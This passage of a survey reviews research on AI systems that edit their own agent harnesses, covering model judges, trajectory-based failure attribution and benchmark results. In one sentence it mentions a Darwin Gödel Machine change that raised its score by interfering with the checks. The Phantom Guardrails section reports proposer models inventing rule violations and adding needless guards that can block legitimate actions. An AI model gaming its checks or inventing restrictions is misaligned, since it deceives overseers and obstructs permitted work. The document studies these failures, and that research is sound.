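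A false pass hides a fault from a proposer that studies only failures, because the proposer never looks at that run. A false fail sends the proposer looking for a fault that doesn't exist, and it may try to fix a harness that was already working.

Even with a perfect test, a pass can come from luck. An agent that solves a task one time in four will sometimes pass on its only attempt, and so get the same result as an agent that always succeeds. Repeating the run helps tell them apart, because the weaker agent has only a 1 in 64 chance of passing three times in a row.

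An agent can also reach the right result by a method that won't work again. The sales agent might copy the March total from an old report it found in the folder. If the system saves the run as an example, later agents may learn to look for old reports. On public benchmarks, the model may have memorized the official fix from its training data, in which case a pass is weak evidence about the harness. A change can also raise the score by interfering with the checks, as happened in a separate experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine.

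### Models as judges

No program can decide whether a research summary is fair or a reply to a customer is tactful, so a system needs people or a model to judge such work. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites research which found that strong models agree with people's preferences on open-ended answers about as well as people agree with each other. The same research found that models favour long answers and their own answers. The bias towards their own answers is awkward for a self-improving system in which one model both does the work and judges it.

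Measuring a judge's accuracy requires an independent standard of correctness, which code provides. Shen and colleagues had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 agent-written Django patches that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The researchers classed 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct, using stronger tests from Yu and colleagues and their own checks of the labels. The models could read the code and run tests they wrote, but could not see the official fix or the benchmark's tests. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work it does before answering.

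At high effort, Opus accepted 45% of the wrong patches, Sonnet 49% and Haiku 51%. At low effort, they accepted 67%, 65% and 78% respectively. Across all nine combinations of model and effort, the reviewers rejected 41% of the wrong patches and 9% of the correct ones.

A reviewer with those average error rates would be a poor filter. In ordinary use, perhaps 17% of the Django patches that pass the original tests are wrong, judging by the stronger tests. About 11% of the patches the reviewer accepted would still be wrong, and about half of those it rejected would be correct, because correct patches are much more common. A proposer that learned from the rejections would spend much of its time trying to fix faults that do not exist.

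The judges may have done better than these results suggest. Accepting 32 of the 55 wrong patches could be reasonable, because the issues may not require the behaviour that the failing tests check. Without those 32, the data no longer support the finding that high effort catches more wrong patches than low effort. The reviewers' reasons were also better than their verdicts, because most rejections of wrong patches named the defect that the failing test had exposed.

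Other evidence suggests that judges miss faults. Shen and colleagues cite a study in which a judge averaged only 55.4% accuracy at detecting deliberately insecure patches. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, its model-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, while experienced engineers who reviewed the same suspect tasks found 249. The largest disagreement was over tests that checked too little. This was the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the model-assisted review.

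A model judge is safer when a program checks the results of its advice. Zhou and colleagues found that methods that edit harnesses rely on model judgments more than other methods do, mainly to decide which component caused a failure. Tests then check the proposed repair, so a wrong diagnosis may do no more than waste an attempt. If the judge also decides whether the repair worked, its mistakes go uncorrected, and repeated selection favours harnesses whose output the judge overrates.

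## Trajectories, the full record of a run

A sales agent that never writes total.txt and one that crashes on its second step both get the verdict "fail". The first agent's trajectory ends with a plausible total on the screen and a "finish" command, while the second's ends with an error message from a tool. From the verdicts alone, a proposer would have to guess what went wrong, but if it reads the trajectories, it can write an instruction about output files in the first case and repair the tool in the second.

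How much a trajectory shows depends on what the harness logs. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected unusually complete records of 220 failed runs from three agent systems. They placed a small program between each system and its language model to copy every request and reply. For each step, the record contains everything the model received (the task, earlier messages and any text the harness inserted) and everything it wrote. For a tool call, the record usually includes the tool's name, inputs, output and status as well. A description of the whole run adds the prompts, the tools and the code that connects them.

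A trajectory shows where an error started and what happened to it afterwards. At step 73 of one run in Zhang, Feng and colleagues' *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a trip-planning agent read a nightly lodging price as the total for two nights. A later check corrected the food and activity budget but left the lodging total wrong. The verdict on the finished plan could not have shown where the error entered or that later checks missed it. Those details suggest two edits, printing the unit next to every price or recomputing the lodging total before the agent finishes.

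### Meta-Harness

In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave a proposer access to the trajectories of every harness it had tried. By their estimate, six earlier methods for improving prompts and programs generated at most 2,000 to 26,000 tokens of feedback per evaluation, mostly as scores, summaries or short excerpts. One evaluation in Meta-Harness can generate 10 million. No model can take in that much text at once, so the proposer is a coding agent (Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6) that searches the records for what it needs.

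1. Start the store. The system runs a few existing harnesses on a set of tasks. Each harness gets a folder with its source code, scores and trajectories.
2. Investigate. The proposer searches the folders with ordinary command-line tools, such as one that finds every line containing a given phrase. It decides which harnesses and runs to examine.
3. Write. The proposer writes new harnesses, typically two or three per round. It can patch any earlier harness or start afresh, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine draws each parent by a formula.
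4. Run. A separate program checks that each new harness works, runs it on the same tasks and stores the results in a new folder.

A typical search tries about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds and takes a few hours. At the end, the system keeps the harnesses with the best trade-offs between accuracy and the amount of text they feed the model. The researchers run the test tasks only after this selection.

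In a search on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the proposer read a median of 82 files per round, about 40% of them trajectories and 40% harness code. Its first two harnesses fixed different bugs but scored 58.9% and 57.8%, below the starting harness's 64.4%. In the third round, the proposer noticed that both contained a new prompt telling the agent to clean up, and concluded that agents were deleting things they still needed. It restored the old prompt and kept two of the fixes, and the resulting harness scored 63.3%. After three more failed attempts, it produced the best harness of the search by leaving the control code alone and adding a snapshot of the computer's files, languages and tools to the agent's first prompt.

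The proposer could have spotted the shared prompt by comparing code and scores, but it needed the trajectories to see what the prompt made agents do.

### What the ablation measured

Lee and colleagues ran the search with less information to find out how much the trajectories contributed. The tasks were text classification, such as predicting a criminal charge from a case description.

| What the proposer could read | Median accuracy | Best accuracy |
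|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Code, scores and model-written summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Code, scores and raw trajectories | 50.0% | 56.7% |

The median harness from the full version beat the best harness from either restricted version. Summaries added almost nothing, probably because they left out the details the proposer needed.

These percentages come from the development tasks, which Lee and colleagues call the "search set". The proposer with raw trajectories had read detailed records of the tasks it was scored on, so some of the 15-point gap may come from fitting those tasks. The comparison includes no test results for the restricted versions. The medians are also taken over the harnesses within a search, not over repeated searches, so they don't show how much the gap would vary between searches.

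Test results for the full version suggest that much of its improvement was real. The chosen harness classified 48.6% of test examples correctly, compared with 40.9% for ACE, a hand-designed harness that accumulates written advice. Most of the lead came from the criminal-charge data, where it scored 45% and ACE scored 29%. On a chemistry dataset, it scored two points lower than ACE. On nine datasets that the search had not used, it averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for ACE.

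In mathematics, Meta-Harness designed a method for looking up solved problems that might help with a new one. On 200 olympiad-level test problems, the method raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which Meta-Harness had not used while designing it. But the method beat a standard keyword search by only 1.3 points.

The Terminal-Bench result is weaker evidence, because Lee and colleagues searched for a harness and scored it on the same 89 tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, the new harness passed 76.4% of tasks, compared with 74.7% for the hand-built harness it started from, a difference of about one and a half tasks. They checked the harness for text copied from particular tasks, but that check cannot detect a general-looking change that happened to suit these 89.

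### The argument for reading trajectories

The case for trajectories over scores depends on the record containing the cause of the failure, the proposer being able to find it there, and the proposer being able to edit whatever caused it. The proposer can then aim its edit at the cause instead of trying changes until one raises the score. If any of these premises is false, the proposer may still produce a confident diagnosis, and the system then wastes its test runs on an edit that fixes nothing.

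### Causes missing from the record

Many logs record what agents wrote but not what they received. One example is Who&When, a widely used set of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Chen and colleagues found that in at least 21% of these runs, developers could not reliably identify the cause of the failure from the log. For instance, if an agent uses the wrong figure, its output doesn't show whether it misread a message or never received it.

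Chen and colleagues measured the effect on their own 220 runs by hiding parts of the record from a model-based investigator. With the full record, the investigator's choice of the step at fault matched the experts' choice in 30% of cases. Without the inputs and the system description, this fell to 17%. Its accuracy in identifying the responsible component was higher and fell less, from 66% to 54%.

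Whoever builds the harness can therefore repair much of this weakness with better logging. Rerunning the task from a suspect step with a changed input adds evidence that no log contains, though in these experiments it raised step accuracy only to 33%. Even a complete log records the text a model produced but not the computation behind it.

### Finding the decisive step

Researchers call the search for the responsible agent and step "failure attribution". They don't all mean the same thing by the responsible step. Who&When uses the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Chen and colleagues use the earliest step after which success is no longer possible:

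$$t^* = \min\{t : \Omega(\tau_{\le t} \oplus \tau') = 0 \text{ for every possible continuation } \tau'\}.$$

Here $\tau_{\le t}$ is the run up to step $t$, $\oplus$ joins it to a continuation, and $\Omega$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent fails to catch it. Under the Who&When definition, the error is the invention, so a proposer would edit the first agent. Chen and colleagues place the error at the check, because the run could have recovered until then, so a proposer using their definition would edit the fact-checking agent.

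In the simplest attribution methods, a model reads the whole log at once, reads it step by step, or repeatedly decides which half contains the error. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng et al., 2026) tested all three on Who&When with the model GLM-5.2, and the methods found the exact step in 18%, 27% and 32% of cases, respectively.

*DeFA*'s own method traces errors backward. It builds a graph that links each step to the earlier steps it used, such as a calculation to the search result that supplied its numbers. A model then marks suspicious steps, follows the links back to their sources and forward to their effects, and chooses the step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In one case, a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists, and answered five instead of six. The wrong count appeared at step 19, based on a comparison from step 16, which used a table retrieved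 at step 12. The table correctly listed *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but the comparison left it out, so the error began at step 16. With GLM-5.2, this method found the exact step in 52.7% of cases.

Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) present *AgentRx*, a system that writes a list of constraints a correct run should satisfy, checks every step against them, and gives a model the violations with the supporting evidence. They report a 75% relative improvement over earlier work in locating the critical step.

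Another approach compares failing runs with passing ones, as HPFA does according to *RecordRoute* (2026). FAMAS, which Deng and colleagues describe, reruns the failed task repeatedly and uses the variation between runs to estimate which steps are suspicious. A passing run can rule out an explanation. If the agent skipped a check in both a failing run and a passing one, the skipped check alone doesn't explain the failure. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) trains a detector only on successful runs. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) objects that such a detector learns only what success looks like. It may flag a step that is unusual but harmless.

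The table gives the best exact-step accuracy in each paper's own tests. The models and definitions differ, so small differences mean little.

| Benchmark | Failed runs tested | Origin of the errors | Best exact-step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | Ordinary runs | 52.7% (*DeFA*) |
| Chen and colleagues' runs | 220 | Ordinary runs | 33.3% (with reruns) |
| *LongRCA Bench* | 1,140 | Ordinary runs | 24.1% (backward tracing) |
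| Who&When Pro | 300 | Injected errors | 80.3% (*DeFA*) |

*LongRCA Bench* is probably closest to the work that self-improving agents do. Its runs average 156 steps, and the original error occurs a median of 48 steps before the end. The best existing method that Zhang and colleagues tried found the exact step in 13.2% of cases. Their own method reached 24.1% by checking whether each suspicious step introduced the error or carried out a faulty instruction from an earlier step.

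The much higher score on *Who&When Pro* calls for some caution. The benchmark replays a successful run up to some step and then injects an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), it keeps only the runs that then fail, so the true cause is known. But injection can leave detectable marks. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 runs by an agent that plays text games. A simple word-based classifier that read each step separately identified the faulty step every time, while three general-purpose models that read the whole run did so only 56% to 59% of the time.

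Models that Xu and Gao trained on the benchmark's answers scored almost 100%, largely because the agent's written reasoning stopped after the injected error. When the researchers added reasoning to the later steps, these models lost between 31 and 99 points. Models without this training lost at most nine, so *DeFA*, which uses such models, probably didn't rely on the missing reasoning. Who&When Pro's runs were easier in other ways, though. They average 7.5 steps, and simply reading the whole log finds about 70% of the errors.

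A third benchmark contains both injected and natural errors. The word-based approach scored 66% on the injected errors, compared with 48% for GPT-4.1, but only 20% on the natural ones, compared with 55% for GPT-4.1. A high score on injected errors is therefore a poor guide to how well a method will diagnose an agent's own mistakes.

Low accuracy on natural failures may partly reflect disagreement about the right answer. When two people annotated the same *LongRCA Bench* run, they chose the same step only 40% of the time, and 38% of the pairs were more than 20 steps apart. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another accepts a solution that starts with code. The paper argues that models look bad at attribution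 mainly because benchmarks accept a single answer, and that repeated attempts by a model recover many of the causes that experts name.

This ambiguity is a bigger problem for a benchmark than for a proposer. If correcting any of three steps would have saved the run, an edit aimed at any one of them may work. A diagnosis that is two steps off can still point to the right instruction or tool.

Experiments on later performance support this more relaxed standard. When Deng and colleagues added their diagnoses to Trace2Skill, a system that turns lessons from trajectories into reusable written procedures, its accuracy on later tasks rose by 6 to 15 points. *AgenTracer* (Zhang et al., 2026) reports gains of 4.8% to 14.2% from giving its diagnoses to existing agent systems. So a proposer can benefit from a method that misses the exact step about half the time. It is less clear whether a proposer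 can benefit from one that misses three times in four, as on the longest runs.

### Causes that an edit can reach

A correct diagnosis is useful to a harness proposer only if a change to the harness would help. *TRACE* (2026) shows the ideal case, using faults that its researchers planted. A skill file assigned invoices under $50,000 to the standard route, although company policy set the limit at $25,000, so the agent sent a $45,000 invoice the wrong way. The trajectory leads back to a single line in that file, and correcting that line removes the cause.

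Some failures have no such line. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* collected 100 failed runs on a tool-use benchmark and set aside 12 because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. In other runs, the harness supplies the right information and working tools, but the model still makes the wrong choice.

Even then, the harness may be able to compensate. *Trace-to-Architecture* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for simulated household tasks that had to cool a mug but took a cup, even though the harness had already put the correct advice in the prompt. In nine of the 13 failures that the proposer examined, the model received the correct advice but did not follow it. The proposer wrote code that rejected any attempt to pick up the wrong kind of object. For anyone who saw only the score, the obvious edit would have been to rewrite the advice.

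### Trace-to-Architecture

Trace-to-Architecture is a procedure for making such choices. It treats a recurring failure as a bottleneck and uses trajectories to work out which part of the harness can relieve it. Scripts first group the failed runs by visible features. The proposer then reads examples from each group and writes a diagnosis that gives a suspected cause, the conditions under which it applies, and the steps that support it.

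The proposer then checks the diagnosis against related runs, including successful ones. If the evidence contradicts the diagnosis, the proposer narrows or withdraws it. If the records aren't enough to determine the cause, the failure stays "unresolved" and the proposer can change what the harness logs next time. This is sensible because it doesn't force an explanation onto every failure.

The diagnosis determines the type of edit. If the model lacked knowledge, the proposer adds text. If advice existed but never reached the model, the proposer changes how the harness retrieves it. If the model received the advice and ignored it, a check in code may work better. Before testing an edit, the proposer writes down which tasks should improve, which passing tasks must still pass, and what evidence would show that the edit took effect. Scores alone can't provide that evidence, because a task may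 pass even though the new code never ran.

The household agent shows why one diagnosis is rarely enough. The first check on object types wrongly blocked the agent from picking up a lamp it needed as a tool, so the proposer revised the check. Completed development tasks then rose from 85 to 98 out of 120, but 17 tasks that the original harness had completed now failed. The proposer had blamed feedback about searching, but the trajectories did not support this. In 16 of the 17 cases, the first error was an action the harness should have blocked, such as taking a second object before putting down the first. With checks for these errors, the harness completed 118 tasks.

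In a simulated science laboratory, the agent had to choose the animal with the shortest lifespan. It chose a frog egg over a baby mouse, even after the proposer had put that exact comparison in its written advice. The proposer then made the harness calculate the ranking and insert it into the prompt, and the agent passed that task and five similar ones.

Wang and colleagues removed parts of a finished laboratory harness to test whether the edits had addressed the errors they targeted. Removing the action checks raised the number of test tasks with a forbidden choice of object from 0 to 30 out of 241. Removing the written advice raised the number with factual errors from 4 to 28. These results link particular edits to particular errors, which a higher total score could not do.

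On test tasks from three environments, Trace-to-Architecture's average score was 6 to 30 points higher than the best competing method's, depending on the model that performed the tasks. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, gained the most. It had first failed 384 app-based tasks because it couldn't make working calls to the apps. With the final harness, it passed 216 of them and failed another 150 for different reasons, such as choosing the wrong record. Harness edits may be unable to fix some of those remaining failures for this model. On the household tasks with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Meta-Harness matched or slightly beat Trace-to-Architecture.

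A more controlled experiment put the diagnostic instructions inside Meta-Harness. Only the instructions for revising the harness changed, while the starting harness, available records, proposer model and budget stayed the same. The mean score on the laboratory tasks rose by 21.6 points, to 52.6, and all three searches with the new instructions beat all three with the old ones. Both versions could read the trajectories, so access to them did not account for the gain. But the new instructions covered testing as well as diagnosis, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

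In the same set of experiments, Wang and colleagues started Meta-Harness from a harness with more detailed logs and extra support functions, but its final score was no higher than without them. More trials did seem to help. In a separate search that started from a simpler harness, Meta-Harness used almost four times as many development runs and scored 66.6 with its original instructions. Careful diagnosis may therefore be most valuable when each run is expensive.

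## Batches of failures

Even a correct diagnosis of a failed run can lead to a useless edit, because the failure may never happen again. Shah and Kathrotia point out that a single failed run mixes random model errors, such as a mistyped search pattern, with faults in the harness, such as a missing check before the agent stops. A proposer that reads only that run may write a permanent rule against a one-off error. Each such rule lengthens the instructions for every later task.

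Chance has a large effect on which runs fail. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve combinations of model, settings and harness ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Runs of the same agent on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text, then followed different strategies. An agent using Devstral-2 failed 36.5% of its runs, but it failed all five of five attempts on only 23.8% of tasks. So about a third of its failed runs were on tasks it solved at least once in five attempts. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports similar inconsistency on four other tasks, where the agent finished in some runs but not in others for 42% of the combinations of task and agent configuration.

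A harness fault can cause intermittent failures. For example, a missing check for an output file matters only in runs where the model forgets to write the file. Shah and Kathrotia even treat a pass on a retry as a sign of a harness fault, because it shows that the model can solve the task.

An error that recurs across different tasks is better evidence of a lasting cause. Suppose a particular slip happens in 1% of runs, independently of the task. Only about one in 3,000 batches of 60 runs would contain it five or more times. If the same error appears five times in 60 runs, it is probably not a rare slip, though it may still come from a limit of the model that no harness edit can fix.

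Grouping failures can also lead to a more general rule. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) describes two failures on AppWorld. In one, the agent had to follow every classical artist on Spotify with at least 16 followers, and it missed one of six. In the other, it had to accept all payment requests from roommates and coworkers on Venmo, and it accepted two out of ten. Both times, the agent treated the first page of results as the complete list. A proposer that saw only the first failure might have written a rule about Spotify artists, but the two together support a rule about retrieving every page.

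### Self-Harness

In *Self-Harness*, Zhang and colleagues built a system that edits its harness in response to groups of failures. The same model solves the tasks and proposes the edits, in repeated rounds of five steps.

1. Run. The system runs the current harness on the development tasks and records the trajectories and verdicts.
2. Label. It gives every failed run a three-part signature that describes the cause of the failure.
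3. Group. It puts runs with identical signatures together and summarizes each group, including its size, some example tasks and the symptoms they share. Large groups that an edit seems likely to fix come first.
4. Propose. The model reads these summaries, along with a list of the parts it may edit, examples of successful behaviour to preserve, and notes on earlier attempts. It writes several small edits, each aimed at one mechanism, and lists what each edit might break.
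5. Test. The system tests each edit separately and merges the ones that pass into the next harness.

The signature of a failed run $r$ is

$$\phi(r) = (c, q, m),$$

where $c$ is what the verifier rejected, $q$ is how the agent's behaviour contributed to the rejection, and $m$ is the general mechanism at work. For the sales agent, $c$ would be the missing file, $q$ would record that the agent's own decision to stop caused the failure, and $m$ would be finishing without saving the answer.

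The third part separates failures that produce the same verifier result. For example, two runs might both exceed the time limit, one because the agent kept repeating a broken command and the other because it started a huge download. They share $c$ but not $m$, and they need different edits.

Grouping failures only when their labels match exactly is predictable once the labels exist. But assigning the labels requires interpreting trajectories, and attribution methods often identify the wrong step as the cause. If two runs that fail for the same reason get different labels, one common fault can look like two rare ones. Zhang and colleagues did not test a version without the grouping, so their results don't show how much it contributes.

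According to Shah and Kathrotia, ActiveSaddler concentrates its test runs on groups of failures that remain unsolved, which avoids retesting tasks the agent already passes. HarnessBank links recurring failure signatures to the source files that earlier edits changed and reuses those edits when writing new ones.

The acceptance test in *Self-Harness* compares the numbers of passes before and after an edit. Let $\Delta_{\text{dev}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{val}}$ be the changes on the development and validation tasks. The system accepts the edit if

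$$\Delta_{\text{dev}} \ge 0, \qquad \Delta_{\text{val}} \ge 0, \qquad \max(\Delta_{\text{dev}}, \Delta_{\text{val}}) > 0.$$

The system therefore rejects an edit that gains five passes on the development tasks but loses one on the validation tasks. It accepts an edit that gains one pass and loses none, although chance alone could easily produce that result, even though the system attempts each task twice.

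Some test of this kind is necessary because an edit can do harm even when the diagnosis behind it looks right. *Harness-R1* (2026) describes a patch by a leading model that lowered the agent's success rate despite a plausible diagnosis. *Harness-R1* also keeps an edit only if rerunning the agent shows that it helps.

### Edits and results

For the model MiniMax M2.5, the final harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 contained three edits.

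| Part of the harness | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Opening instruction | Inspect the workspace and find the smallest place to edit | Also identify the required output, create a first version early, and then improve it |
| Working instruction | Make concrete, narrow changes | Also use the correct format for structured content, such as images |
| Run control | Switched off | After 50 tool calls, tell the agent that it seems stuck and should take the smallest remaining step, then check the result |

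The sales agent needed the first edit. In a real task, the agent had to count the tokens in a dataset. Under the original harness, it explored the data at length but never wrote an answer file. Under the edited harness, it found the relevant part of the data, computed the count, wrote the file and read it back to check.

In the third edit, code controls when the message appears, but the model can still ignore it. The limit of 50 could also interrupt an agent that is making steady progress on a long task. The acceptance test would reveal this only if the task pools contained such tasks.

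The other two models got different edits on the same benchmark. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B tended to retry failed commands, so its harness gained a rule against repeating the exact same command. GLM-5's harness gained an instruction to install tools so that they stay available in later shell sessions.

On AppWorld, the harnesses for all three models gained a rule to retrieve every page of results. In one MiniMax run, the agent had to collect money from people who hadn't paid for a dinner. With the original harness, it requested payment from all seven participants. With the edited harness, it read every page of transactions, found that four had already paid, and asked only the other three.

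Zhang and colleagues tested the three models on three benchmarks. The table gives pass rates with the initial and final harnesses.

| Benchmark | Model | Development tasks | Validation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | MiniMax M2.5 | 43.0% → 50.0% | 40.5% → 61.9% |
| | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15.1% → 36.0% | 23.8% → 38.1% |
| | GLM-5 | 47.7% → 57.0% | 42.9% → 57.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | MiniMax M2.5 | 51.5% → 58.2% | 34.8% → 40.9% |
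| | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20.1% → 42.5% | 18.2% → 39.4% |
| | GLM-5 | 53.7% → 58.2% | 48.5% → 50.0% |
| AppWorld | MiniMax M2.5 | 51.7% → 62.8% | 45.6% → 55.0% |
| | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25.0% → 60.0% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| | GLM-5 | 47.8% → 92.2% | 41.1% → 77.8% |

Every pair improved on both sets of tasks, but the acceptance test makes that likely, since it rejects any edit that lowers either score. The sizes of the gains are more informative. GLM-5 gained 36.7 points on AppWorld's validation tasks, which is hard to attribute to luck. On SWE-bench Verified it gained 1.5 points, or one extra pass in 66 attempts. The initial harness was also deliberately bare, with a short prompt and basic tools for files and commands, so it had obvious gaps to fill.

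*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), however, found no average improvement on a separate set of test tasks. Three models had an average pass rate of 63.2% on these tasks both before and after the harness was edited. The experiment divided Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the benchmark, into 45 development, 10 validation and 34 test tasks. It used a different system, Agentic Harness Engineering, in which one agent looks for the root cause of each failure and compiles an overview, and another edits the harness.

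Ten validation tasks are too few to filter out bad edits reliably, so a larger pool might have given a better result. Wang and colleagues also suggest that the remaining failures may come mostly from the models, because a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most tasks the models can solve. That could help explain the difference from *Self-Harness*, whose models started with much lower pass rates on a similar benchmark.

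### Phantom Guardrails

A proposer asked to fix failures may also find some that never happened. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Phantom Guardrails* with a simple board game in which the right response was sometimes to change nothing.

The proposer read the records of 12 games, with each move tagged as legal or illegal. It could then enable any of four guards, pieces of code that check or change what passes between the agent and the game. One repaired malformed moves, one added notes to the board without any real effect, one blocked moves off the board, and one blocked violations of a "special rule", which meant illegal castling. The game generator could not produce illegal castling, so the researchers inserted it by hand when they wanted a real violation.

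Each of five models made 12 proposals in each version of the test.

| Games shown to the proposer | Runs that enabled the special-rule guard |
|---|---|
| Real violations | 60 of 60 |
| Only legal moves, no pattern | 0 of 60 |
| Only legal moves, some squares repeated | 15 of 60 |

The models could therefore recognize a real violation, and they left the guard off when the games had no distinctive features. They enabled no guards in 54 of those 60 runs, and only the ineffective note-adding guard in the other six. But when an agent happened to play the same square more than once in a few games, some proposers reported a violation. One model, glm-5.1, said the agent had broken a special rule against playing a square twice. The game had no such rule, and those moves were all tagged "legal".

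The 60 correct detections did not depend on matching the word "special". When the researchers removed that word from the guard's description and disguised the castling as an ordinary move marked illegal, all 60 runs still enabled the right guard.

### When proposers invent failures

In these single proposals, the false alarms appeared only when three conditions held together.

- The pattern resembled a familiar rule. Many board games restrict repeated positions or occupied squares. When the researchers planted repeated squares deliberately, 13 of 60 runs enabled the guard. With patterns that don't resemble a common rule (moves in one column, along a diagonal or in the corners), none of 180 runs did.
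- The rules might have been incomplete. A short note stating that the legality tags covered every rule of the game reduced the false alarms from 15 to 0 out of 60.
- The instructions presupposed failures. The original prompt described the games as failing and asked for guards to remove the failures. A neutral prompt, which asked for whatever guards the games justified, also reduced the false alarms to 0 out of 60.

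Zero cases in 60 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, so these changes may not eliminate the problem entirely.

The results also depend heavily on one model. Of the 15 false alarms, glm-5.1 produced 11, in 12 runs. Another model produced three, a third produced one, and the other two produced none. Three models tested later produced two false alarms in 36 runs. The overall rate of 25% is therefore a poor estimate for any particular proposer, and the evidence for the three conditions comes mainly from glm-5.1.

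In a separate simulated environment, the researchers varied the number of real failures and counted how often eight models chose the matching guard. Out of 40 runs at each level, the models chose it in none with no failures, 20 with five, 21 with ten, and 25 with fifteen. Proposers there tended to miss real failures rather than invent them.

Another of the researchers' experiments shows that unnecessary fixes are difficult to measure. Proposers seemed to add security defences to harmless data in 59 of 60 runs, but some of the "harmless" text contained real attack instructions. After the researchers removed these and other flaws, words such as "password" led to defences in 12 of 60 runs and ordinary words did in 9 of 60, a difference that chance could explain.

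### Guards that accumulate

The useless guard did no harm in the game, because there was nothing for it to block. In a real harness, it would add code to maintain and could slow the agent down. A guard based on an invented rule could also block legitimate actions, as when the household agent's object check stopped it from picking up a lamp it needed.

Wang and colleagues then ran the proposers in a loop that could add guards but never remove them. The loop accepted any proposal that did not lower the score, the share of games without a failure. On the games with repeated squares, the score was perfect from the start, and the proposers were told this in the prompt every round. The instructions were also neutral. The useless guard was still in 1 of 60 harnesses after the first round, 8 after the second, 10 after the third and 11 after the fourth.

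A neutral prompt was therefore not enough to keep models from adding the guard in the loop. The model deepseek-v4-flash never enabled the guard when it made only a single proposal, but it added the guard in 5 of 12 loops, probably because it was asked in every round what to add. glm-5.1 also added the guard in 5 of 12 loops, down from 11 of 12 single proposals.

On average, a harness without the guard had a 5% chance of acquiring it in each round. If that rate stayed constant, 64% of harnesses would have the guard after 20 rounds. But this projection is weakly supported, because the experiment ran for only four rounds, in which 1, 7, 2 and 1 harnesses acquired the guard.

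The researchers also tried stricter acceptance tests on games with some real failures. When the loop required a higher score, 2 of 60 harnesses still acquired the useless guard because it was in the same proposal as useful fixes. The most effective test required the proposer to name a game in which the guard would remove a failure, and a program checked the claim. Under this test, no harness acquired the useless guard, and all 60 acquired both useful ones. When glm-5.1 cited a game with a repeated square as evidence, the program rejected the proposal.

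That remedy needs a program that can recognize every relevant failure, which is easy to write for a small board game but hard for most real work. An ordinary verifier can do some of this checking by confirming that the cited run failed and that the edited harness now passes the task.

Letting the system delete guards also helps, but only if its records are accurate. In the second simulated environment, the proposers removed a useless guard 88% of the time when asked to look again. Giving them a record of how much each guard had helped raised this to 94%. But when the record wrongly listed a useful guard as worthless, they removed that guard 96% of the time.

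*Self-Harness* has some protection against invented failures. Its groups contain only runs that the verifier rejected, the proposer can ignore weakly supported groups, and each edit is tested separately, so a useless edit can't pass because it was tested with a useful one. Verifier errors remain a problem, because several false failures of the same kind could form a convincing group even when there is no real fault.

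### What successful runs add

Successful runs rule out wrong explanations of a failure. They also show which behaviour an edit needs to preserve, so *Self-Harness* includes examples of that behaviour.

Most experiments on the value of failed and successful runs concern memory, in which a model turns past runs into written lessons for later tasks. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) compared lessons from failures, lessons from successes, and both together. An agent using GPT-5.5 worked through four sequences of 200 tasks each. Each task required finding suitable tools among hundreds and calling them correctly. After every 20 tasks, the system revised its lessons, keeping up to ten of each kind. The results cover the 720 tasks after the first 20 in each sequence.

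| Lessons available | Needed tools found | Tool calls that were correct | Turns per task | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 50.5% | 6.1 | 68.1% |
| From failures | 81.0% | 49.0% | 6.3 | 71.0% |
| From successes | 78.7% | 56.2% | 5.4 | 72.2% |
| From both | 81.1% | 53.7% | 5.5 | 73.2% |

Lessons from failures mainly led the agent to search more widely and to keep working on unfinished parts of a request. Lessons from successes mainly reduced wasted calls. With both kinds of lessons, the agent found about as many tools as with failure lessons alone, in nearly as few turns as with success lessons alone. The differences in correct answers among the three kinds of memory were small enough to be due to chance. The combined memory could also hold twice as many lessons, so some of its advantage may have come from the extra text.

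In this experiment, "failures" and "successes" meant parts of a run, not whole runs. A proposer that sorts runs only by their final verdict misses any good searches in failed runs and any wasted calls in successful ones.

Other experiments also support using both successes and failures, though their results differ on which is better alone. In *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026), an agent completed 61.2% of simulated household tasks without memory, 83.8% with corrections from failures, 86.8% with memories of successes and 96.3% with both. *MAGE* (2026) found that adding the agent's own successful reasoning to its failure memories improved results on all five reasoning benchmarks. On a question-answering benchmark in *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents* (2026), the scores were 51.6% with failures alone and 50.8% with successes alone, a difference too small to distinguish from variation between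 runs.

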